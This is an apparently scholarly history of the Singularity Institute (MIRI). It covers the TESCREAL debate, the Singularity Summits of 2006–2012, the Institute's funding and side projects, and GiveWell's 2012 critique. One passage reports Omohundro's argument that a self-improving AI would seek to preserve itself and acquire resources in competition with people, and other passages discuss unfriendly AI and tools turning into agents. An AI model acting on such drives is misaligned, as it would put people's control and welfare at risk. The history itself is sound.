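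This suggests a more basic objection to the co-optation story. Co-optation needs two parties, and there may have been only one. In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued for a single family of ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for its seven overlapping members: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (belief in a coming superhuman intelligence), cosmism (a close relative of extropianism), rationalism (the community Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning), effective altruism (the use of evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter enormously). In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres places both the race to build AGI and the warnings of extinction within this family.

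Their evidence is partly historical. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, the values behind much of the drive for AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which sought to improve the human race by controlling who had children. They also point to the people and organizations that connect the seven groups, and to a shared belief that a technology powerful enough to create paradise is powerful enough to destroy humanity. On their account, the threat makes believers want to build the technology first rather than stop.

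The Singularity Institute had several early links to transhumanism. In May 2000 Yudkowsky was signing his messages as a member of the Extropy Institute. The Singularity Institute sponsored the 2004 and 2005 conferences of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded in 1998. In 2010 Vassar sat on the board of the transhumanist organization Humanity+, which Goertzel chaired. *The Plan to Singularity* is even better evidence, because it explicitly argues that the danger of extinction is a reason to build superhuman AI quickly.

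The link to eugenics is weaker. Farman confirms that the biologist Julian Huxley, who held eugenic views, coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957. But futurists picked up the related words through Robert Ettinger, who promoted freezing dead bodies for later revival, and Ettinger did not cite Huxley when he wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972. Some transhumanists have since claimed Huxley as a forerunner, which is revealing, but it is weaker evidence of a link than a continuous line of influence would be.

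Critics still use the argument. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) builds on it with a study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers it classified as AI safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. That result follows partly from the method, because Silva and Oduro used a language model to assign each paper to exactly one field, and their definition of AI ethics included research on discrimination while their definition of safety did not. The finding that only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, against 78 per cent of ethics papers, has the same weakness. The figures show how completely researchers have separated the two subjects, but they cannot show that a eugenic inheritance caused the separation.

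Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the acronym captures something real. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly and that AI will do much to shape it. Yet Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Andreessen holds that those who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech. A medieval peasant would notice these shared beliefs but could not predict from them how either would vote. Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a debate as a creed that everyone in it holds. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

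Brennan's view is more convincing for the Institute after 2005. A challenger can come from the same circles as the people it later challenges, as Daniel Ellsberg came from the defence establishment. Gebru and Torres are right about the period up to about 2001, when Yudkowsky was an extropian who wanted what other extropians wanted and there was no challenger to co-opt. Once he believed that building AI hastily could kill everyone, he was asking its builders to solve a problem that most of them did not think they had.

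Their argument does help explain why the alliance was so easy. The Institute already shared mailing lists, conferences and friends with the people it wanted to reach. The argument also suggests that neither side was likely to ask whether most people want a superintelligence, because an organization that expects a well-designed one to be wonderful will argue instead about how and when to build it.

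Shared ancestry is a much weaker guide to what people end up demanding. Brennan notes that Torres, who left longtermism because they came to see it as dangerous, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is.

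## The Singularity Summit, 2006–2012: who spoke and about what

The Singularity Summit, which the Institute ran from 2006 to 2012, was its biggest effort to reach people outside its circle. Joshua Fox, who had followed the Institute since 2005, described the idea behind it in *The Singularity Wars* (2013). The Institute invited "geek heroes", people admired by technical audiences, to talk about whatever interested them. By appearing, they showed that they took the Institute seriously, even if they did not share its views. The Institute hoped to gain press coverage, donors and recruits, and its staff got a chance to explain why AI might be dangerous.

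As with the peace groups that relied on former defence officials, the audience might leave with the guest's message instead of the host's. How far that happened at the Summit depends on what the guests talked about and what attendees remembered.

### From a free day at Stanford to a $585 weekend

The first Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about minds and computers together, hosted it. Yudkowsky forwarded the press release to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006). The six co-sponsors were the Institute, Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, a biotechnology company, a design studio and a student transhumanist club. Kurzweil gave the keynote, and Thiel moderated with Tyler Emerson, who ran the Institute at the time.

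The release defined the Singularity in Kurzweil's terms. Todd Davies of Stanford mentioned that some people thought the Singularity might be dangerous. The Institute's goal, "to ensure the creation of beneficial AI", appeared near the bottom, among the descriptions of the sponsors.

When *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life extension blog Fight Aging!, called the Institute the main force behind the event, Emerson wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate. He insisted that it was a Stanford event. The association with Stanford was useful for an organization with no professors of its own. MIRI later credited itself, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the conference.

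Admission was free. An event listing by michaelroyames (2006), *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, put the hall's capacity at about 1,800, and CNNMoney's *Readying a radical business plan* (2006) described the hall as full. From 2009 the conference alternated between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Year | Venue | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Memorial Auditorium, Stanford | About 1,800 seats, full |
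| 2007 | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | About 600 |
| 2008 | Montgomery Theater, San Jose | 500, sold out |
| 2009 | 92nd Street Y, New York | More than 800 |
| 2010 | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | – |
| 2011 | 92nd Street Y, New York | More than 700 expected |
| 2012 | Nob Hill Masonic Center, San Francisco | More than 800 expected |

The attendance figures for 2007 to 2009 come from reporters and attendees. Those for 2011 and 2012 come from advance publicity, so they may be too high. The first audience was probably the largest. Over the years, the conference went from one day to two and its price rose.

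A weekend ticket cost $498 in 2009, according to the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009). Two hedge fund managers told Myers they had flown in from London because the Singularity mattered to their long-term investments. By 2011 the price was $585. In *$100 off for Less Wrong* (2011), Louie Helm, who worked for the Institute, offered a $100 discount to readers of the rationality website LessWrong. One reader replied that he still could not persuade his family to come, and that fan conventions usually charged less than $100. The Summit had once been open to anyone who reserved a seat, but it now mostly reached people who already cared about its subject or could treat the fee as a business expense.

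### Sorting the talks

MIRI's web page *Singularity Summit* lists the titles of talks from all seven years, which allows a rough count by subject. The table below covers the first, middle and last Summits. It leaves out welcomes, panels, conversations and question sessions, and sorts every other talk by its main subject. A talk counts as "AI risk" if it was mainly about harm from advanced AI or how to prevent it. "AI in general" covers building, using or predicting machine intelligence, including software copies of human brains. Everything else is "other futurism", including some talks that had little to do with the future. Where a title was unclear, a press release or a listener's description sometimes clarified the subject.

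| Year | Talks counted | AI risk | AI in general | Other futurism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11 | 2 (18%) | 3 (27%) | 6 (55%) |
| 2009 | 26 | 1 (4%) | 10 (38%) | 15 (58%) |
| 2012 | 14 | 1 (7%) | 6 (43%) | 7 (50%) |

The two talks on AI risk in 2006 were Bostrom's, on AI and existential risk, and Yudkowsky's, on the human importance of the intelligence explosion. The only clear case in 2009 was "Shaping the intelligence explosion", by Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute. In 2012 it was Muehlhauser's "The Singularity, Promise and Peril". The 2012 programme had 20 speakers, but six of them only opened the event, took questions or shared a session for Thiel Fellows, young people whom Thiel paid to pursue projects instead of going to university.

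The rest of the programme was broad. The 2009 summit included talks on quantum computing, macroeconomics and breeding animals for long life. In 2012 the psychologist Steven Pinker spoke about the decline of violence, Temple Grandin about the different ways people think, and the science writer Carl Zimmer about viruses.

A looser classification would give higher shares. According to the 2006 press release, Kurzweil would also discuss how humans could stay in control, and Christine Peterson would discuss how to bring humanity safely through the Singularity. The philosopher Max More asked whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom". Including these three talks raises the 2006 share from 18 to 45 per cent. For 2009, the looser classification would add Yudkowsky's talk on cognitive biases and giant risks; Salamon's second talk, on how important it is to know what matters; and Goertzel's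 talk on "beneficial" AGI, bringing the share to 15 per cent. For 2012, it would add Vinge's talk on "first movers", bringing the share to 14 per cent.

A stricter classification might even exclude Bostrom, since the release advertised his talk with the question of whether superintelligence could *reduce* other existential risks, such as war fought with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had argued in 2000 that it could, and that this was a reason to build it quickly.

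The share is low throughout under the strict count and falls steeply under the generous one. The exact size of that fall is not very reliable, because 2006 had only 11 talks and reclassifying one changes that year's share by nine percentage points. MIRI's list also has gaps. It omits a 2009 talk on DNA by Ned Seeman, which a writer for The New Atlantis, a conservative-leaning technology journal, attended and considered a sidetrack.

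The choice of years matters too. In 2007 at least four of the 19 individual talks (21 per cent) dealt with AI risk, and they had more substance than their titles suggest. Bailey (2007) described them at some length in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI able to improve itself would behave like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. Whatever its goal, it would try to be efficient, preserve itself, acquire resources and find creative new ways to achieve that goal. The drive to acquire resources could put it in competition with people.

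At the same Summit, J. Storrs Hall asked what rules could govern such a machine. He thought fixed rules would age badly, and illustrated this by trying to apply the Code of Hammurabi to the Enron fraud. He recommended giving AIs something like a conscience. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine an AI with the values of the ancient Greeks, which would have ruled out a civilization that abolished slavery and gave women rights. Charles Harper of the Templeton Foundation worried that science creates new kinds of power faster than cultures learn to handle them.

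This was a real discussion of the Institute's subject, and speakers gave several answers. On the strict reading, 2006 had only two talks on AI risk, and 2009 and 2012 had one each.

### What reporters and visitors took home

The San Francisco Chronicle previewed the first Summit by asking what would happen to "mere mortals" if superintelligent machines arose. The opening of the article, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, quoted Yudkowsky on both halves of the Institute's message, that the outcome could be "very, very good if we get it right" and very, very bad otherwise.

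CNNMoney's report, published two weeks later, was about business opportunities. It covered the prediction by Sebastian Thrun, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, that there would be reliable self-driving cars in cities by 2010, and described how they might affect trucking and roadside restaurants. It also repeated Kurzweil's predictions about ageing, hunger and death, and invited readers to send in their own "Singularity-based business plans". It mentioned neither the Institute nor any danger from AI.

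The Institute called its 2008 conference "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership". According to *the singularity will go mainstream* (2008), the main thing one visitor learned there was that long-term business plans without a section on the singularity would soon look incompetent. Such a section could cover preparing for danger, but the visitor's example was how the singularity would affect "the take-up of your product".

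The Summit's speakers included critics of Kurzweil as well as supporters. In 2006 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used his own cartoons to rebut Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers, as the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson recorded in *short attention span theater* (2006). The environmental writer Bill McKibben appeared by life-size video link to argue for "being good enough". In 2008 the Institute arranged for Kurzweil to debate John Horgan, who doubted the whole idea of a singularity. In 2010 the biologist Dennis Bray gave a talk on what cells can do that robots can't.

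Inviting sceptics to speak is good evidence that the organizers were not just promoting their own views. But most of these critics disputed whether machines would ever match human minds, while the Institute's argument assumed they would and concerned what would happen next. A debate between Horgan and Kurzweil did not address that question, because it could persuade listeners either that they had nothing to fear, if they agreed with Horgan, or that they had a great deal to look forward to, if they agreed with Kurzweil.

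Kurzweil's dominance of the conference went beyond the number of talks he gave. In 2009 the master of ceremonies introduced him as the reason everyone was there, according to The New Atlantis (2009). He spoke last on the opening day and ran 20 minutes over, the only speaker to do so. The magazine's writer, who was hostile to the whole enterprise, compared him to a king descending after the play to give his judgment. But Myers, who was more sympathetic, also reported wild applause.

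Salamon had opened that day with a speech that a writer for The New Atlantis described as a standard account of "promise and peril" that dwelt much more on the promise. The speech was probably "Shaping the intelligence explosion", the one talk in the 2009 count that was clearly about AI risk. If so, the writer did not hear that talk as a warning.

Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, spoke more plainly. He told Myers that people after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish". A year later, The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* reported a starker claim he made at a reception in an apartment that Thiel had lent for the evening. Either robots will kill you and everyone you love, he said, or you will live forever. Vassar thought clever people could make a strong case for each. The article used his claim early on to show why the subject mattered, but most of the rest was about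 the speakers' inventions and eccentricities. Gregory Stock advised everyone to drink more coffee, and Steve Mann played "House of the Rising Sun" on an instrument made of water jets.

Lev Grossman's long article about Kurzweil in Time (2011) also drew much of its colour from the 2010 Summit. Grossman described the atmosphere as a mixture of "Davos and UFO convention". An android chatted with visitors in a corner, and enthusiasts handed out pamphlets about building independent communities at sea. AI was the main topic, with life extension second. Grossman explained that the Institute wanted AI to be friendly, and he called introducing a superior life-form into one's own biosphere a basic Darwinian mistake. He gave these points only a few sentences in several pages about Kurzweil, who expected to live long enough to become immortal.

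At the last Summit, in 2012, the balance was much the same. Muehlhauser told the audience that an advanced AI would probably not serve human goals, and that saving the world would require new mathematics. Mic's *Human Immortality* reported this fairly, but its headline was about living forever. A man in his sixties asked Kurzweil, who was about the same age, whether they would both make it, and Kurzweil thought they had a very good chance. The article's writer, Hamdan Azhar, described an audience certain that the future would be radically different and better.

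### What the Institute got back

The famous names did help with credibility, at least among science writers. Respected professors were supposed to get strange ideas a hearing by being willing to discuss them. In his account of the 2009 Summit for Scientific American, Zimmer assured readers that David Chalmers, one of the world's best-known philosophers of mind, was "not, in fact, insane". Zimmer returned as a speaker three years later.

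Computer scientists were probably harder to impress. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. This is only one student's account, but the Institute had been holding these conferences for three years by then, the first at a university an hour's drive from Berkeley, and AI researchers were the people whose behaviour it most needed to change.

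Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) that earlier Summits had succeeded with the media but not as fundraisers. By 2011, however, LessWrong commenters understood the conference to be a source of income. The Summit also produced contacts, including two founders of the AI company DeepMind who spoke in 2010.

It is less clear whether the Summit produced recruits. Fox gave most of the credit for finding committed researchers and organizers to LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had built by writing about how to think clearly. A commenter on Fox's essay explained that writing about high technology had not attracted enough people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways", so Yudkowsky decided to gather people who reasoned well and return to AI later. The comment was about the Institute's writing, but a conference on high technology presumably drew a similar crowd. If so, the Institute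 could easily attract futurists, but they were not especially useful to it.

The alliance with Kurzweil was also looser than it looked to the audience. Another commenter, who had consulted the Institute's board minutes, reported that Kurzweil did not know he was on the board for most of his time there, apparently because he and Emerson had misunderstood each other.

### Bridging or dilution?

The Summit was arguably a case of frame bridging. Its audience already believed that machines would one day be much more intelligent than people, which was the part of the Institute's case that other audiences found hardest to accept. A speaker only had to add that such a machine might not have good goals.

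Bailey's 2007 article suggests that this could succeed, because the Institute persuaded him without asking him to give up any of his politics. He was a libertarian who was confident in progress, and he rejected Harper's worry about power because he thought modern history showed people handling it better and better. But he doubted that governments could safely monopolize AI or stop others from building it in secret. He concluded that everyone should "hope for and support" the Institute's efforts to create a friendly AI first.

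On stage that year, Yudkowsky presented the three schools of thought about the Singularity as views that "support each other". Bailey's account of the talk mentions none of the contradictions between them that Yudkowsky pointed out in his essay three weeks later, though Bailey may have left them out. It was natural to stress the common ground when supporters of all three schools were in the hall.

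The argument for dilution starts from the two camps' disagreement about what to do. Between sessions in 2007, Thiel gave an interview that Reason published as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard", because he feared that dangerous people would otherwise develop the same technologies. He also praised the Institute as a group of very smart people working on an important problem. He saw no conflict between these positions, and the Institute had given him little reason to see one, since it still planned to build a superintelligence itself.

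The Institute's own website, for which Kurzweil was not to blame, made things worse. A month before the Institute's first big public event, the site still advertised a goal the Institute had abandoned. In the discussion beneath the Fight Aging! post in April 2006, a reader named Kip Werking complained that the Institute seemed optimistic about the Singularity and obsessed with bringing it about. Michael Anissimov, who knew the group well, answered that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking then quoted the website, which described the Institute's mission as accelerating the Singularity "in order to hasten its human benefits". Emerson admitted that some of the site was four or five years out of date.

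Publicity for the Summit also moved away from AI. The 2006 release was about superintelligence and paired most of the main speakers with a question related to it. In 2011 the organizers called the Summit the leading conference on emerging technologies, although its central theme was IBM's Watson, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* An announcement carried by RoboticsTomorrow, *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012), put AI third in a list of technologies, after robotics and regenerative medicine. This is frame extension, and one LessWrong commenter wanted to take it further by adding a dealers' room for makers of longevity supplements and recruiters from AI start-ups.

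Fox judged that the Summit was "always off-topic" for the Institute and had more in common with Singularity University. He added that the Institute's own speakers often strayed into rationality and scientific method, as Yudkowsky did in his 2009 talk on cognitive biases. "Always" is too strong given the 2007 programme, but he seems to be right about the later years.

Speakers who didn't really agree with the Institute could vouch for it much better than those who already did, for the same reason that Martin Luther King was more useful to President Johnson as an independent ally. A supporter who replied to Fox therefore seems to have been wrong to find it "bizarre" to give them stage time. Speakers who had nothing to say about the Institute's subject did the Institute more harm. Pinker did not mention the singularity in his 2012 talk. Kurzweil spoke next and used Pinker's figures on violence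 as further proof that everything was improving exponentially, so an unrelated talk ended up supporting the idea of accelerating change.

On balance, the Summit worked as bridging in its first two years and mostly as extension after that. The public heard a diluted warning, but the Institute's own beliefs were diluted much less, since Muehlhauser was still giving the warning plainly in 2012. The Institute did not need Kurzweil or Thiel to push it in this direction. A broad programme with famous speakers was easier to sell at $500 a ticket, though the 2007 Summit had already drawn about 600 people with a programme that had far more about the dangers of AI.

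## Donors, side projects and outside criticism before 2013

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute about their work and its cost. His published notes give two reasons to suspect that the Institute had drifted from its mission. One wealthy donor supplied a large part of its income, and its staff were working on several projects with no obvious connection to AI.

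### How much came from Thiel

The staff told Karnofsky that the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that income, or between 36 and 50 per cent. The Summit made only a slight profit. Salaries were modest: Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000, and Salamon $36,000.

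These were rough estimates. Willey wrote afterwards that gross receipts for 2009 had been $631,794 and that those for 2010 would be higher. The tax filings bear her out. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives these figures from them:

| Year | Donations | Income from programmes | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 |
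| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 |

The Summit probably explains the gap between the staff's figure of $500,000 and the $644,669 in spending. It brought in all the programme income at that time, so if it roughly broke even in 2010, everything else cost about $490,000, which is close to the staff's figure.

If Thiel's $250,000 all arrived in 2010, it made up 33 per cent of the Institute's donations and 27 per cent of its total revenue that year, according to the filings. The Institute ended the year with a surplus of $270,229, so on the same assumption it could have narrowly covered its expenses without his gift. It had much less room in 2011, when spending rose by nearly half, donations fell and the year ended in a small loss.

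The Institute already depended on a few rich people in the 2000s. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader deciding whether to donate, worked through its tax forms for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He had expected a broad base of small donors and admitted that he "must have been out to lunch" to think so. In 2007, for example, Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Reinhart also noticed that the Institute's reserves would cover less than a year of its spending at the time.

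### Did the money steer the Institute?

Sociologists use the term resource dependence for the pressure that comes with money an organization can't easily replace. The funder doesn't have to give orders, because staff can usually guess what would please him. In the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong post about how the Institute was run, a commenter with experience of Wikimedia said that Wikimedia sought many small gifts partly to limit the influence of large donors.

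Thiel had explained his priorities publicly at the Institute's own conference. On 4 October 2009 he read the Summit audience a list of possible disasters and asked which ones worried them. The New Atlantis estimated that about 10 per cent raised their hands for robots killing humans, 30 per cent for runaway biotechnology and 30 per cent for a Singularity that took too long to arrive. The last option drew laughter and applause, but Thiel was serious and called it perhaps the most dangerous scenario of all. He argued that lenders and governments had already counted on future growth, and that if technology failed to deliver it, there would be more crises like the one the country had just been through.

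If Thiel's money had steered the Institute, its staff should have begun to share his worry about slow progress, or at least to favour projects that brought new AI to market. Karnofsky gave them a chance to argue for such projects when he remarked that they had few patents or commercially viable inventions. They answered that their mission was to get Friendly AI built before the unfriendly kind, and that publishing knowledge useful for building any advanced AI could work directly against it. Karnofsky thought that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to earn money and prestige by selling something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff disagreed, but said they were still discussing the question and might change their minds.

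This is decent evidence against the prediction, though weaker than it looks. The Institute had no speech recognition software to hold back, so it gave up nothing measurable by being cautious. The answer also didn't require it to contradict Thiel publicly, the way King contradicted Johnson over Vietnam. By 2012 the stated reason had changed from danger to a more ordinary objection. Muehlhauser wrote that commercial products would mostly be large distractions from the core mission.

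The staff also passed up a chance to ask for money. When Karnofsky asked whether more funding would let them expand, they said they had no immediate plans for it, although building a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. People mainly concerned with maintaining their organization would probably have answered differently, especially to someone who advised donors for a living.

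Thiel may never have wanted the Institute to agree with him. Karnofsky could find no public statement by Thiel or Kurzweil endorsing its specific views, and he gathered from their Summit talks that they disagreed with those views. He thought they might be supporting the Institute because of the Summit, or to raise interest in ambitious technology generally. A donor with those aims was already getting what he paid for. Thiel could also afford to back several different projects, and he invested in the AI company DeepMind as well.

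The Institute was beginning to find large donors who did accept its argument. Its staff told Karnofsky about Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal. He found no one and became a donor.

### Nutrition, rationality and the visiting fellows

The case for drift is stronger in how the staff spent their time. In early 2011 Vassar was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. Murray understood that it would also run experiments and give promising young scientists a place to work without teaching or applying for grants. The panel was supposed to help people directly and to show that some people are better than others at making sense of the world.

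Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences, his series of online essays on rationality, into two popular books. The Institute had already been treating this writing as part of its charitable work. A comment under *SIAI Fundraising*, an earlier LessWrong discussion of the accounts, quotes the 2009 tax form, which listed the essays and the planned book as an accomplishment alongside the Summit and the visiting fellows. The expense was listed as $83,934.

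Murray ran the visiting fellows programme, which brought interesting people to live and work with the Institute for a few months. It cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 over a full year, more than a third of the budget the staff had quoted. They said it had almost paid for itself in donations. That spring they were about to replace it with a summer "Rationality Bootcamp".

These projects went wrong in different ways, if at all. The expert panel is the clearest case of drift. Vassar openly wanted to move the Institute towards important problems "beyond AI", and a better understanding of diets would do nothing to make AI safe. The panel is a poor example of goal displacement, though, because Vassar seems to have cared about the problems themselves. The staff told Karnofsky that the panel might end up outside the Institute.

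The fellows did work on AI, modelling "friendliness" and revising a theory of decision-making. They also thought about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens. Reinhart's list of work from 2009 includes five papers by fellows and researchers, all about AI or its consequences. One, by Carl Shulman, is on arms control and intelligence explosions.

But the Institute also scored the fellows with an internal point system, which hints at goal displacement. A staff member described the system in the comments on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Fellows got points for writing conference papers and for earning "karma", the votes that LessWrong readers give to posts they like, but not for finding and fixing problems in how the Institute ran. A conference paper might at least reach someone new, whereas karma mostly measured popularity among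 people who already read the site. The same staff member had offered to help the organization directly and was told that this would be a waste of talent. Another commenter remembered the programme as a way of finding future managers, so the recollections conflict.

### Was the rationality writing a distraction?

In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox credited LessWrong with finding good people but called the rationality work a distraction when judged as a strategy for saving humanity from AI. A commenter defended the work as a deliberate way to recruit clear thinkers before returning to AI.

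The Institute had offered a version of this defence earlier, which is some evidence that it was not invented after the event. The 2011 interview notes list "evangelism" among the Institute's main activities and describe it as groundwork for a future Friendly AI team. In 2012 Muehlhauser also argued that the Institute had to build a movement before it could start such a team, because otherwise it could get neither the money it needed, at least a few million dollars a year, nor enough brilliant, altruistic people to choose from. His examples of movement-building included the Summit, LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry, which had proved surprisingly good at attracting mathematicians' attention.

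Fox had found the Institute in 2005 by stumbling on its website and had assumed that others would do the same. He eventually accepted that the rationality work "did a much better job of bringing in good people". The man defending the strategy conceded that the writings about AI had attracted plenty of useful people, including Fox and Louie Helm, but not enough.

Reinhart is a small example of how this could work. He became curious about the Institute through its rationality camp and pledged enough money to send someone to the camp. He then read eight years of the Institute's tax forms to check what he was paying for, and decided to give more. The Institute gained a donor this way, but it was also short of researchers.

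On balance, the rationality programme looks more like recruitment than drift, at least in intention. The Institute moved it to a separate organization in 2012, which suggests that the Institute did not see the programme as an end in itself. It is harder to judge whether the programme was worth the years it took, because nobody seems to have set a target for it, such as a number of AI researchers to produce by a certain date. Without a target, staff could always say that the return to AI was coming.

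### GiveWell's first assessment

Karnofsky was sympathetic at first. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors to do good.

The discussion that followed was largely about "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a trap in reasoning about tiny probabilities. A stranger promises you an astronomically large benefit in return for your wallet. However unlikely he is to keep the promise, he can always name a benefit large enough to make the bet look worthwhile when you calculate its expected value. Some of the Institute's supporters seemed to Karnofsky to be arguing this way, since they held that saving the human race was worth paying for even if the chance of success was infinitesimal.

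Nick Beckstead, who later worked with Karnofsky, answered with the example of voting. In some American states, a single vote has about one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody dismisses voting as a case of Pascal's mugging. Suppose an effort had the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With about seven billion people alive, that cut would save an expected 70 million lives, so the effort would save about seven lives on average.

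Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't bother him as long as he could trust them. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But he had no idea how likely the Institute was to succeed, and could not comfortably put its chance above any particular figure. Beckstead's arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't help someone in that position. The Institute agreed with Karnofsky. Its staff told him in 2011 that others might use the mugging argument on their behalf, but that they did not use it themselves.

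### The critique of May 2012

By 2012 Karnofsky had talked at length with the Institute's supporters, and he no longer thought his objections were a layman's misunderstandings. He published them on LessWrong in May.

His first objection was that an AI built to pursue a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if its designers did everything right. He put the chance of a bad outcome above 90 per cent even if the Institute had a formal argument for the safety of its design and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it before the AI was switched on. The goal or the AI's picture of the world might be subtly wrong. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and this one would depend entirely on an untested theory.

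Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can take it or ignore it. Karnofsky called software like this a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then describes that action to a person, along with the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. He argued that almost all existing software could run as a tool, so a very advanced AI probably could too. Such a tool might even help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the Institute's current theories unnecessary. He also argued that the Institute might be making the danger worse by encouraging people to think about building agents.

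His third objection was that the Institute's work might be irrelevant. Its scenario needed a sudden jump to an AI far beyond human ability, and he saw no good public argument for one. If better and better specialised tools arrived first, they might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the Institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. He also saw a more than 90 per cent chance that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

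Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both replied. Muehlhauser accepted that building a Friendly AI was very hard, but argued that not trying was worse, because someone would then almost certainly build an unfriendly one. That answers the first objection only if there is no safer option, so much of the argument depended on whether tool AI would be safer.

Yudkowsky answered that calling a program a "tool" did not make it much easier to engineer. A program that plans for people has to model the world and work out what they want, just as an agent does, and if it gets this wrong, people may carry out a disastrous plan without understanding it. He accused Karnofsky's side of lacking the outlook that "most math kills you, safe math is rare and hard". On incentives, Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

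A systems administrator in the comments may have made the best argument of all, drawn from his everyday work. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it answered reliably, he let it act by itself so that it would stop interrupting him. On this account, tools turn into agents because people are busy, even if nobody is reckless.

On relevance, Muehlhauser said that the Institute did not want to bet on one design or one scenario. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people liked, and that someone should become expert in that problem before it arose. This argument did not depend on a sudden jump in capability. It is more persuasive than the one Karnofsky attacked, but it is also a different argument. Outside criticism had made the Institute state its purpose more exactly, and Muehlhauser conceded that its earlier arguments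 had often been vague.

### Doubts about the organization

Karnofsky's complaints about the Institute itself were harder to answer. He said it had won few impressive endorsements, given the importance of its claims, and avoided tests that it might fail. Its supporters credited it with unusual rationality, but he saw no achievements to match. It seemed to spend most of its time on activities other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080, and in his view had never given the public a satisfactory explanation.

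He concluded that people who cared about the Institute's mission should not give it money for now. They could put their donations into a fund reserved for reducing existential risk and wait for a better option.

Muehlhauser had read a draft and said that most of the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or ones the Institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. He said the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. Two former employees had stolen the money, and the Institute had won court judgments against both but had recovered only a few thousand dollars. At least three staff members now checked the bank accounts regularly.

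The Singularity Institute's future executive director spent more than a hundred hours as an intern in 2011 helping the staff write its first strategic plan, as he recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. The Institute was then about eleven years old. When he became executive director later that year and phoned its advisers, most were pleasantly surprised, because nobody at the Institute had ever asked them for advice. He also recommended the book *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

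Yudkowsky wrote that he had been unable to run the organization and had known it, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. By his account, the Institute survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because funding was "available nonetheless".

This suggests that the donors affected the Institute in a way that resource dependence theory does not predict. Thiel and the others do not seem to have pushed it towards their own views. They kept funding it while it was badly run, so it did not face the pressure to improve that more demanding donors might have applied. Muehlhauser doubted that a lack of money had been the obstacle. He pointed out that many of his reforms cost very little, and that others cost less than things the Institute had already paid for, such as Goertzel's research and apartments in downtown Berkeley for the fellows.

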